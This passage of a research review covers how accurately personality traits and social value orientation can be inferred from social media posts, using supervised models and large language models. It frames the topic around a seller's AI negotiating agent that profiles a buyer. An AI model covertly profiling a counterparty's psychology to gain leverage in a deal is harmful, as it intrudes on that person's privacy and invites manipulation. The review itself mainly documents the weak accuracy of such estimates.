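This produced 51,060 numbers per person. Park and colleagues dropped those with no clear relation to the trait and compressed the rest to 5,106. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues later compared ways of compressing a similar table of people and words in *Latent human traits in the language of social media* (2018). Factor analysis, which treats part of the variation as noise, gave better predictions than singular value decomposition.

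Park and colleagues fitted their model on 66,732 people and tested it on another 4,824, all of whom had written at least 1,000 words. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.38 with self-reports. The correlations were lowest for agreeableness and neuroticism, at 0.35 each. Part of the error came from the questionnaires. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.31 among people who had answered 20 questions, rising to 0.40 among those who had answered 100. A 336-question version brought no further improvement, so better questionnaires can't remove all of the error.

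### Is a computer a better judge than a friend?

The best-known result in this field comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which drew on 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-question personality test. Predictions from the volunteers' Facebook Likes correlated with their own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports that the computer needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

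The 0.56 figure is hard to compare with other results. Marengo and Montag list the same work's correlation for each trait, including 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.40 for neuroticism, and the five average 0.43. The higher figure must come from a different calculation or a different group of users.

The comparison with friends wasn't quite fair either, because the computer had been trained to match people's self-descriptions, flattery included, while the friends were trying to describe the person. Park and colleagues found a similar result among 745 users, with average correlations of 0.39 for the computer and 0.32 for friends, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They suspected that the friends did badly because they had answered only two questions per trait. In other research, people who know someone well usually reach 0.40 to 0.60. When Park and colleagues averaged the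 computer's estimate with the friend's, the correlation rose to 0.45, so each estimate contained information that the other lacked.

In the bicycle sale, a supervised model could probably judge the buyer's personality about as well as an acquaintance who had filled in a very short questionnaire about him. The seller has no such acquaintance to ask, so even this estimate would give her new information.

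### Pooling the studies

Two meta-analyses give a better idea of typical accuracy than any single study. The first, by Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), found average correlations of 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.33 for neuroticism, as reported by Panfilova and Turdakov (2024) in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. Marengo and Montag objected that it included studies of single indicators rather than full predictive models, and analysed 23 studies of models that used Facebook data. They found average correlations of 0.28 for agreeableness and 0.33 for neuroticism. Squared, these correlations mean that the models explained about 8% of the differences between people in agreeableness and 11% in neuroticism.

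The two meta-analyses agree closely, but much of their evidence overlaps. Seventeen of Marengo and Montag's 23 studies used data from myPersonality, whose users were mostly young, and more than 60% of those in the main samples were women. There is less evidence about middle-aged men on other platforms in 2026. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, studied a different population. He collected 17 million comments by more than 10,000 users of Reddit, an anonymous discussion site, and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 for the Big Five, similar to those on Facebook.

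Marengo and Montag also examined why some models are more accurate. Correlations were about 0.24 higher on average in studies that combined several kinds of footprint, such as posts and activity counts, and in studies that added demographic information. The studies differed in other ways too, so adding data may not improve a particular model. A model that combined Likes, language and pictures from 5,670 users reached a correlation of only 0.11 for agreeableness.

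### Asking a language model for a rating

A large language model can estimate the buyer's traits from only his posts and an instruction, whereas the supervised method first needs data from thousands of volunteers. The instruction lists each trait to be scored, possibly with definitions. Researchers call this a zero-shot estimate because the model receives no examples of posts with known scores.

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested this on 1,000 myPersonality users who had answered the 100-question test. They took each user's latest 200 status updates, which averaged 17 words each, and divided them into ten batches of 20. For each batch, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five and to answer with numbers only. The prompt named the traits but did not define them.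 They ran this process three times, so each final score was an average of 30 ratings.

Averaging across batches is useful because one batch may cover a bad week. If the buyer scores 2 for agreeableness on his posts from the week of a cancelled train and 4 on each of the other nine batches, his average is still 3.8. Repeating the request for the same batch helped much less, since GPT-4's agreeableness scores from different rounds correlated at 0.94. Its errors were therefore mostly the same in every round, and more repetitions would not average them out.

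The average correlation with self-report was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 for both together. Park and colleagues' model, trained on questionnaires from more than 66,000 people, had done somewhat better. The language models came close without any training for the task, and they achieved much of their accuracy from a single batch of 20 updates. Both models are now several generations old. Peters and Matz expected better results from models that could read a person's whole history at once. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared newer models' estimates with self-reports.

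The table shows the correlation between estimated and self-reported scores for each trait in Kosinski and colleagues' study of Likes, Park and colleagues' study of language, Peters and Matz's test of GPT-4 and the two meta-analyses.

| Trait | Likes (2013) | Language (2014) | GPT-4 (2024) | First meta-analysis (2018) | Second meta-analysis (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
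| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Emotional stability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

### The language models' errors differ between groups

Peters and Matz also compared the average ratings with people's own scores. Both models rated users as less agreeable and more neurotic than the users had rated themselves. The models also exaggerated the difference between men and women. Women described themselves as slightly more agreeable than men did, but the gap was far clearer in the models' ratings. On agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, the models' ratings differed more from self-ratings for men than for women.

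Yet the correlations with self-report did not differ significantly between men and women. This can happen because a correlation depends on whether the model ranks people correctly, not on whether all the scores are too high or too low. If a model rated every man half a point too low on agreeableness, its errors for men would be larger, but it would rank them just as well.

If the bicycle seller's agent compares the buyer's score with the average for all users, the buyer may look less agreeable than he is simply because he is a man. Comparing him with other men would remove that part of the error, but the agent would then need to know or guess his gender.

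Both models also rated older users as more agreeable than younger ones, although the users' own answers showed no significant difference. The size of GPT-3.5's errors differed by age on three traits, but the size of GPT-4's did not. Peters and Matz could not tell whether such differences came from stereotypes in the models' training text or from differences in how groups express themselves online.

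### What reveals an anxious person

Low emotional stability, or neuroticism, shows up mainly in language that expresses distress. People who score high on neuroticism use words such as "I", "me" and "mine" more often, according to early research that Park and colleagues cite. Swearing and the word "depression" are also associated with neuroticism. "Depression" is much rarer than swearing, so a model must be trained on a very large sample to weight it accurately.

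Neuroticism has several components, and some are easier to estimate from posts than others. Park and colleagues compared their language-based neuroticism scores with a detailed questionnaire that 348 users completed. The scores correlated at 0.37 with a tendency to depression and 0.35 with anxiety, but at only 0.10 with immoderation, the tendency to give in to cravings. An agent looking for impulsive buyers would therefore learn little from such a score.

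Contacts and activity are less informative. Panfilova and Turdakov cite a review of 159 studies which found that people high in neuroticism tend to have small online networks and post little. The review found no convincing evidence that they spend more time on social media or behave more aggressively there. In a large myPersonality study that Marengo and Montag include, a model using only activity statistics, such as numbers of friends and posts, reached 0.31 for extraversion, 0.23 for neuroticism and 0.05 for agreeableness.

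### Why agreeableness is usually the hardest to read

In Park and colleagues' data, people who used positive words such as "great" and "wonderful" tended to be more agreeable, and people who used words such as "damn" and "bullshit" tended to be less agreeable. But the same words also distinguish people high in conscientiousness from careless ones. The two traits correlated at only 0.17 in people's own answers, but at 0.44 in the language-based estimates. The bicycle buyer's polite posts might therefore mean that he is soft-hearted, or that he is organized and will check the price of every similar bicycle. Park and colleagues could have separated the traits better by removing the shared words, but this would probably have made both estimates less accurate.

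In a model by the psychologist David Funder, accurate judgment of a trait requires that a person behave in a way relevant to the trait, and that a judge be able to see that behaviour, notice it and interpret it correctly. Extraverts easily meet the first two conditions because they write about parties and add many friends. Agreeableness probably shows most in how someone treats another person, for instance in whether they let an insult pass or insist on a refund. Status updates address all of a user's friends at once, so they show few such moments. Likes show even fewer, and the connections that models find between likes and traits can be obscure. For example, Kosinski and colleagues found that people who liked Hello Kitty tended to be low in agreeableness.

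Self-report may be part of the problem. Agreeableness is a flattering trait, and Park and colleagues suggest that friends may judge it more accurately than people judge themselves. A model trained on friends' ratings might better predict how the buyer will behave towards the seller, even if it agreed less with his self-rating.

To find out which signals a model relies on, Panfilova and Turdakov trained neural networks on 753,252 posts and reposts by 1,358 users of VK, the largest Russian social network, and measured how much each input affected the predictions. For agreeableness, the influential emotions in posts were joy, sadness and anger, along with a neutral tone. For neuroticism, they were sadness, surprise, fear and anger, along with a neutral tone and posts about drugs. Activity measures, such as the number of pages a user followed, influenced the agreeableness model more than most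 of the others. An input can strongly affect a prediction without making it correct, so this finding need not contradict the 0.05 from Facebook.

The evidence that agreeableness is the hardest trait to predict is mixed. Marengo and Montag found it significantly harder to predict than extraversion and openness, but not than the other two traits. The earlier meta-analysis detected no differences between traits, and GPT-4 did about as well on agreeableness as on any other trait. Park and colleagues' language-based agreeableness scores correlated at 0.41 with cooperation and 0.36 with trust, as measured by the detailed questionnaire, compared with 0.20 for sympathy and 0.18 for modesty. The scores therefore seem to best capture the parts of agreeableness most relevant to bargaining, which is useful for a negotiating agent.

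### Methods in use in 2026

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, divide the recent history into three periods. Questionnaires dominated until about 2020. Researchers then turned to pre-trained language models such as BERT, which they adapted to personality by further training on labelled texts. Since 2023, they have mostly used large language models. For reading existing posts, the survey describes several methods:

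- **Zero-shot prompting** is the method that Peters and Matz used.
- **Few-shot prompting** adds a few example texts with their correct ratings to the instruction.
- **Chain-of-thought prompting** makes the model work through intermediate steps, such as identifying emotions, before it gives a rating.
- **Retrieval** finds psychological literature and similar labelled profiles and gives them to the model along with the posts.
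- **Fine-tuning** trains the language model further on labelled texts.
- **Distillation** uses a large model's analyses to train a small one that is cheaper to run.

Fine-tuning a language model is still a supervised method, because it needs people whose scores are known. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (2026) cites several studies that fine-tuned language models on social media text to predict Big Five scores. A private seller's agent would more likely use zero-shot prompting, which requires no volunteers. A marketplace or social network could train a model, because it could invite its millions of users to take a personality test.

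Newer methods don't always produce what a negotiator needs. PostToPersonality, Li and colleagues' example of retrieval, sorts people into Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that the survey rates as poorly validated. The agent might learn from such a type that the buyer prefers thinking to feeling, but wouldn't get a score for agreeableness. Li and colleagues also warn that language models' accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the instruction, and that the models' reasoning is hard to check.

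Gjurković designed a method that is easier to check. It searches a person's comments for statements that resemble items in a validated questionnaire, so "I can never stay angry with anyone" might match an item about forgiving others. Each match counts for or against a trait, and a reader can see the sentences behind every score. The method can also leave a trait unscored when it finds too few matches, as it might for agreeableness if the bicycle buyer had posted only football results. Kosinski and colleagues' regression would still calculate an agreeableness score from his Likes, because it produces a number for anyone with at least one Like.

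## How far can an estimate about one person be trusted?

The bicycle seller's agent can nearly always get a score for the buyer's agreeableness. How far the score can be trusted depends on whether it is repeatable, stable and valid. It is repeatable if the model gives the same score when run again on the same posts. It is stable if posts from a different year lead to a similar score. It is valid if it agrees with an independent measure, such as the buyer's own questionnaire answers. A score can be repeatable and stable without being valid, like the reading from a broken bathroom scale that always shows 60 kilograms.

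### Two years of Facebook posts

Marengo, Montag and Settanni checked all three properties in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*. In 2018 they recruited 1,214 Italian Facebook users, about three quarters women and about three quarters aged 25 or younger. Each person filled in the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has two questions per trait, and gave access to their previous two years of Facebook activity. Participants averaged 35 entries in the latest year and 59 in the year before.

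The researchers gave each year's entries separately to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with a short definition of each trait, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. They repeated every request ten times, and the models had no access to earlier answers.

The models' answers were highly repeatable. For agreeableness, more than 98% of the variation in Gemini's scores came from differences between people rather than between runs. For GPT-4o, the share was 89%. Averaging ten runs brought this share to about 95% or more for every trait in both models.

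Stability from one year to the next was much lower. With both models averaged, the two years' scores correlated at 0.51 for agreeableness and 0.46 for neuroticism. The two models' scores for the same year correlated more strongly, at about 0.69 for agreeableness and 0.53 for neuroticism. If an agent gets the same estimate from a second model, that is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because both models may misread the same posts in the same way.

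The models' estimates agreed weakly with the questionnaire. Even after averaging over both models and both years, the correlation was 0.14 for agreeableness and 0.13 for neuroticism. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 0.24 and 0.18, because those are corrected for noise in the questionnaire. All of these correlations hold age and sex constant, so they exclude any accuracy that comes only from telling men from women.

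Both models also rated people as much less agreeable than the people rated themselves. The averaged agreeableness scores had a root-mean-square error of 1.62 points on the seven-point scale. This measures the typical error, giving large errors more weight. Marengo, Montag and Settanni compared this with random guesses between 1 and 7, which had an error of 2.42.

The language models did worse on all five traits than someone who guessed the average score for everybody, which is a harder baseline to beat than random guessing. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, report questionnaire scores for 601 users from the same Italian data collection. Their agreeableness averaged 5.29, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Guessing 5.29 for everybody, without reading any posts, would have had a typical error of 1.11 points, compared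 with 1.62 for the models. The models were only slightly worse on neuroticism (1.47 against 1.42).

An agent could repair most of this by treating the model's score as a small adjustment to the average:

predicted agreeableness = 5.29 + 0.14 × 1.11 × z

Here z is how many standard deviations the buyer's score is above the model's average. A buyer with a z of 1 would get a prediction of about 5.45. The typical error would be 1.11 × √(1 − 0.14²), or about 1.10 points, so using two years of someone's posts would reduce that error by about one percent.

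### Newer models and other kinds of text

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so a newer model might do better. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-5 mini, on interviews with American adults. Participants talked about their previous day, a difficulty in their lives, and recent good and bad events. Of the 555 people interviewed, 518 had usable scores on a ten-question personality test.

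The answers were again repeatable. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on 50 of the interviews, at least 81% of the variation in each trait came from differences between people. But no correlation between the estimates and self-reports exceeded 0.27. *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations for GPT-5 mini of 0.06 for agreeableness and 0.02 for neuroticism, neither distinguishable from zero. Telling the models to reason step by step did not consistently help, and it increased the disagreement between models.

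The researchers had removed common English words from the transcripts. Lists of such words normally include "I" and "my", which anxious people use more than others do, so the removal could have hidden useful evidence. But *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used the transcripts in conversational form, and GPT-5 mini did no better (0.07 and −0.03).

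Training improved the estimates considerably. In the same 2026 experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and questionnaire scores of 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The correlation rose to 0.63 for agreeableness and about 0.41 for neuroticism. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports, from a large sample, that more customized models agreed better with self-reports and that models without any training for the task did worst.

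The 0.63 is imprecise because the test group had only about 104 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.73. It may also partly reflect differences between groups. The participants came from five projects, on firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured people, first-year students and community adults, and the interview questions varied between projects. If firefighters are on average less agreeable than students, a model could do fairly well just by recognizing firefighters, but that would not help it distinguish between individual firefighters or bicycle buyers.

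There is also evidence that language models can assess personality well without being trained for the task. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as acquaintances' ratings usually do, or better, and averaging across models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which matters because those don't depend on the personality questionnaire. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* found an average correlation of 0.42 between language models' ratings of short diaries and self-reported psychiatric symptoms.

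*Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan press release about Wright and colleagues' work, reports just over 160 participants. It suggests that AI may understand people better than their families do, but later says that the researchers did not test this directly. They also did not examine whether accuracy differs by age, gender or race.

A model that can ask questions may do better still. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (*Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, on subjects such as the last time someone had asked them for a favour. The correlations with a 50-question test ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Only 33 people took part, so the true figure for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the chat-based profiles as accurate as their questionnaire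 results, even though the two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness. A buyer's agreement with his profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

These results suggest that accuracy depends more on the kind of text and the training than on how recent the model is. People who keep a diary for researchers talk at length about their feelings and daily lives. The bicycle seller's agent has only what the buyer chose to post, and no labelled examples of other buyers to learn from, so its accuracy is probably closer to the Facebook results than to the diary results. But GPT-5 mini is a small model, and a stronger one might find more in the same posts.

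### What a correlation means for one buyer

Correlations are hard to translate into decisions. A more concrete measure is how often the agent would correctly place a buyer above or below the population median. Guessing gets this right half the time.

Suppose that the estimate E and the trait T both follow a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations from the average, they are related by

T = r × E + √(1 − r²) × N,

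where N is random noise with the same bell curve, unrelated to E. On a graph of E against N, people scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. E and T fall on opposite sides of the median only in two wedges of the graph, each with an angle of arccos(r). Those wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the full circle, so the chance of a correct placement is

1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The table applies this formula to several results for agreeableness. An agent could also act only on its strongest estimates, so the last column gives the chance that a buyer whose estimate is in the highest tenth really is above the median.

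| Correlation | Source of the estimate | Correct side of the median | Above the median if the estimate is in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | GPT-5 mini, interviews | 52% | 54% |
| 0.14 | Two models, Italian Facebook posts | 54% | 60% |
| 0.24 | The same, corrected for questionnaire noise | 58% | 67% |
| 0.32 | GPT-4, myPersonality posts | 60% | 72% |
| 0.40 | Park and colleagues' supervised model, 100-question test | 63% | 77% |
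| 0.63 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, interviews | 72% | 91% |

At a correlation of 0.24, the agent would misjudge 42 buyers out of 100, compared with 50 if it tossed a coin. It would make fewer mistakes if it judged only the buyers with the most extreme estimates, but then it would have no useful estimate for most buyers. Even among those who look most agreeable, a third would be less agreeable than the median person.

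The median is a slightly harsh test, because many of the mistakes involve people near the middle, for whom the distinction hardly matters. But the range of possibilities for one person is also wide. If a buyer's estimated agreeableness is one standard deviation above average, again with a correlation of 0.24, the best guess is that he is 0.24 standard deviations above average. The 95% range runs from 1.66 below average to 2.14 above, so he could be more disagreeable than about 95% of people or more agreeable than about 98%.

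The same estimates can be useful for a group. If a marketplace uses estimates this accurate to split 100,000 buyers into two halves, the half with higher estimates will almost certainly be more agreeable on average. Unlike the bicycle seller, who has one buyer, the marketplace can profit from a small average difference over thousands of sales.

### How much of the error comes from the questionnaire?

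The comparison so far treats the buyer's questionnaire answers as the truth, but two questions can't measure agreeableness precisely. If the answers contain random noise, even a perfect estimate of the trait would not correlate perfectly with them, so the comparison would understate the model's accuracy.

Psychologists often judge noise by Cronbach's alpha, a number that normally lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people answer the questions about a trait consistently. Among the Italian users, alpha was only 0.32 for agreeableness and 0.53 for neuroticism. The standard correction is

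corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the questionnaire).

This gives 0.14/√0.32 ≈ 0.25 for agreeableness (Marengo, Montag and Settanni got 0.24, presumably from unrounded figures) and 0.13/√0.53 ≈ 0.18 for neuroticism. The link with the underlying trait is therefore stronger than with the answers, and for agreeableness the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median rises from 54% to 58%.

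But alpha may be the wrong measure of reliability here. The questionnaire covers each trait with two deliberately different questions. For agreeableness, one is about being sympathetic and warm, and the other is about being critical and quarrelsome. Someone who is both warm and quarrelsome will give answers that look inconsistent but are accurate. Marengo and Settanni note that alpha may not suit two-question scales, and that when Italians take the test twice, their scores correlate at 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the trait. With a reliability of 0.79, the corrected correlation for agreeableness would be just 0.14/√0.79 ≈ 0.16.

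The retest figure has the opposite weakness. If the buyer misunderstands a question the same way both times, his answers agree but still mismeasure the trait. The best correction for agreeableness is probably between 0.16 and 0.25.

The correction removes only random noise, so it doesn't correct for flattery either. It also magnifies sampling error. In a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.14 is roughly 0.08 to 0.20, and dividing by √0.32 widens it to about 0.15 to 0.35.

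Also correcting for noise in the model's own scores would make the correlation look higher still. Researchers sometimes do this to estimate how closely two underlying qualities are related, but the corrected figure would mislead a negotiating agent, which has to act on the noisy score.

The brief questionnaire may not explain the whole gap between the Italian results and GPT-4's 0.32 in Peters and Matz's test. Users in that test had answered a longer questionnaire, but GPT-4 was also given several times as many posts per person as the Italians wrote in a year.

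### Too few posts, or old ones

Many people post rarely. Zhu and colleagues tested how GPT-4.1 mini performs with little text by giving it only the first 100 words of each interview. Most correlations fell below 0.06. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.22 with the first 1,000 words, but 0.13 with the full transcripts, which averaged almost 3,000 words. A hundred words is about six status updates of average length, so an agent that finds a nearly empty account should probably ignore it.

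The model's output may not show the agent that there was too little text for a reliable estimate. Matšenas and colleagues cite an experiment by Piastra and Catellani in which GPT-4 estimated traits from written text and its stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. According to the research news service 360info, the model often reported high confidence in estimates based on too little data. An agent would do better to set a minimum amount of text in advance than to rely on the model's stated confidence.

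In the Italian data, entries from the year before the questionnaire year were about as informative as recent ones. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.11 with the older entries and 0.14 with the recent ones, and for neuroticism it was 0.13 with the older entries and 0.09 with the recent ones. The older year also had more entries, which may have made up for their age.

Marengo and Settanni examined ten years of Facebook Likes from 601 people. They grouped the liked pages into 20 topics and correlated each topic with each trait, year by year. The correlations were small but mostly stable over the decade. People high in conscientiousness, for example, consistently liked fewer pages about music and video games. The main exception was openness, which correlated more strongly with recent Likes than with old ones.

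No topic's average correlation with agreeableness or emotional stability reached 0.10. Kosinski and colleagues had predicted both traits more accurately by combining many individual pages, whereas Marengo and Settanni examined broad topics one at a time. The age of a Like seems to matter less than whether it was ever informative.

### Another platform or language

Much of the evidence comes from older Facebook posts in English. The lower correlations among Italian users could be due to the language, the shorter record, the brief questionnaire or changes in how people used Facebook by 2016. The two studies differ in all of these ways, so comparing them cannot separate the causes.

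Wu and Zheng (2019), in *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, collected the latest 20 status updates from each of 123 students in China, where people use WeChat and QQ instead of Facebook. Between 14 and 16 strangers read each student's updates and rated the student's personality. A single stranger's ratings correlated with the students' self-reports at 0.15 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. Averaging the strangers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.23 for agreeableness and 0.27 for neuroticism.

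These were human judges, so we can't infer from the result how well a language model would do on Chinese posts. It does show that posts on other platforms and in other languages carry roughly the same modest amount of information about personality. It's harder to know whether one person would get the same score on two platforms. If the bicycle buyer is polite on Facebook under his own name and rude on Reddit under a pseudonym, the agent's estimate may depend on which account it finds.

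### Posts that people polish and posts that AI writes

People post partly to make an impression. Costello (2020), in *Human And Computerized Personality Inferences From Digital Footprints On Twitter*, distinguishes identity claims, which are deliberate signals about oneself, from behavioural residue, the traces people leave unintentionally. A profile biography is mostly a claim, while the list of accounts someone follows is mostly residue, because few people follow an account in order to be seen following it. Posts mix the two. An agent designed to discount posturing might therefore give more weight to the accounts a buyer follows, although these may contain little information about agreeableness.

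Self-presentation distorts the ranking only if some people polish their image more than others. When Wu and Zheng asked the Chinese students how they hoped to come across, the students wanted to seem considerably more conscientious and somewhat more open than they had rated themselves. Strangers' judgments still tracked the students' self-ratings on all five traits. But a single stranger's accuracy was lowest for conscientiousness, at 0.07, and that trait also had the largest gap between how the students rated themselves and how they wanted to seem. This fits the idea that polishing makes a trait harder to judge, though one example can't establish it.

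None of these students had money at stake. A buyer who knows that sellers' agents read his account has a reason to post about the bargains he drove and the deals he walked away from. We can't learn from these experiments how much people would tailor their posts this way, or how well language models would detect it.

Text written with AI is a newer problem. The Facebook data in these studies date from 2018 or earlier, before people could ask a chatbot to write their posts. In *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025) gave two small language models the first half of people's stream-of-consciousness essays and had the models write the rest, sometimes with the writer's Big Five traits as a guide. The continuations were consistently little like what the people had written.

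This is only indirect evidence. Two essays can differ in wording and still reflect the same personality, and someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph keeps more of their own style than someone who has it write the second half. Still, if a chatbot that tends to write politely wrote the buyer's thank-you notes, the agent could easily mistake that politeness for the buyer's own.

### Passing states that look like traits

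In one interview from Zhu and colleagues' data, GPT-5 mini described a student's week accurately but treated it as her personality. The student had talked about a week of sorority recruitment, full of parties, group photos and new friends. The model rated her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5 and her agreeableness at 4.0, while she had rated herself at 2.0 on both.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much of what people express in a post is temporary. They took 1,667 Reddit users and three posts from each, all from different discussion communities. Two text-analysis tools extracted features from each post, and GPT-4o used the features to answer personality and other questionnaires as if it were the author. The researchers treated each score as a sum:

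score = trait + state + measurement error

Across 26 scales, including the Big Five, only 26% to 28% of the variation came from traits, the stable differences between people. The rest came from states, which vary between posts by the same person. Adjusting for the typical tone of each community barely changed these shares.

Harry and colleagues conclude that state outweighs trait, but the 72% to 74% they attribute to state also includes measurement error. That error may be large, because the two text-analysis tools' scores on the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. The researchers point out that the tools agreed much better, at 0.71, on the overall pattern of a post's 26 scores, but some of that agreement could arise because the scales have different ranges and averages. The users did not fill in questionnaires, so nobody knows how well the stable 27% or so matches their actual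 traits.

Whatever the mixture of state and error, averaging over more posts should reduce it. If a single post is 27% trait, the standard formula for the average of k posts is

share of trait = 0.27k / (1 + 0.27(k − 1)).

This gives 53% for three posts, 79% for ten and 93% for 35. By this calculation, the buyer's moods would hardly affect an agent's estimate based on a year of his posts.

The Italian results are less encouraging. Although those users had dozens of entries in each year, their scores from two consecutive years correlated at only about 0.5. Facebook entries are shorter than the Reddit posts, so each contains less information. Some influences on a person's posts also last for months and don't cancel out within a year. If the bicycle buyer got married last summer, for example, most of his thanks may have gone to wedding guests.

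## Can social value orientation be inferred from online behaviour?

Prosocial bargainers tend to demand less and concede more, so the bicycle seller's agent might gain more from knowing the buyer's social value orientation (SVO) than from knowing his Big Five scores. Far fewer researchers have tried to predict SVO from online behaviour than have tried to predict the Big Five. Psychologists measure SVO by having people divide points or money with a stranger, rather than by asking them to describe themselves.

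### Two ways to measure it

The Triple Dominance Measure consists of nine questions, each with three ways to divide points. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, print all nine. One of them offers these options:

| Option | Points for you | Points for the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 480 | 480 |
| Individualistic | 540 | 280 |
| Competitive | 480 | 80 |

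If w is again the weight a person gives to the other's payoff, the prosocial, individualistic and competitive options are worth 480 + 480w, 540 + 280w and 480 + 80w to that person. The prosocial option is best for anyone whose w is above 0.3, and the competitive option for anyone whose w is below −0.3. A person with a negative w is willing to give up points to leave the other worse off. Someone who chooses the competitive option over the individualistic one gives up 60 points to reduce the other person's payoff by 200.

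Anyone who chooses the same kind of option at least six times out of nine gets that label. Someone with five prosocial and four individualistic choices remains unclassified. Chawla and colleagues used this kind of test for the campsite negotiators. Their "proself" group includes both individualistic and competitive people.

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a finer test, the Slider Measure. It has six main questions, each with nine possible divisions of points arranged along a line. Suppose the bicycle buyer answers as follows, with his own points first.

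| Question | One end of the slider | Other end | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 68 / 58 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 75 / 75 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |

He keeps 83 points on average and gives 73. His score is an angle:

SVO angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)) = arctan(23/33) ≈ 34.9°

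The formula subtracts 50 because the ends of the sliders lie on a circle centred on the point where both people get 50. An angle of 0° means the other person gets 50 on average, and larger angles mean more generosity. If the buyer had taken the most points for himself in questions 4, 5 and 6, his averages would have been 92.5 and 55.8, and his angle would have been only 7.8°.

Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, classify people by their social value orientation angle as competitive below −12.04°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, and altruistic above 57.15°. The buyer is prosocial at 34.9° and would be individualistic at 7.8°. Most of the study's American participants were individualistic or prosocial, with peaks near 10° and 35°.

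### The two tests often disagree

Liu and colleagues compared the tests using data from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. The Triple Dominance Measure left 1,349 of them unclassified. Among the other 6,672, the tests agreed on the category 69.6% of the time. Two tests that handed out the same numbers of labels at random would agree about 44% of the time. Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

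kappa = (0.696 − 0.440) / (1 − 0.440) ≈ 0.46.

Competitive people account for more than a third of the disagreement. Of the 913 people who scored as competitive on the Triple Dominance Measure, only 166 did so on the Slider Measure. Four of the six sliders can't separate competitive from individualistic people, because the same choice is best for both. Merging the two groups into one proself category, as many researchers do, raises agreement to about 78%. More than one person in five is still prosocial on one test and proself on the other.

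Merging them also hides a difference that could matter to a negotiator. Liu and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which competitive negotiators opened with higher demands than either of the other groups but also made larger concessions.

A person's SVO can also change. Frei and colleagues gave the Slider Measure to the same people up to six times between 2015 and 2019. Scores correlated at 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four, compared with a four-year correlation of 0.68 that they cite for agreeableness. People were fairly consistent in whether they considered the other person at all, but less consistent in how much. If the seller's agent relies on the buyer's posts from 2022, it may be estimating an orientation he no longer has.

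### When people tweet

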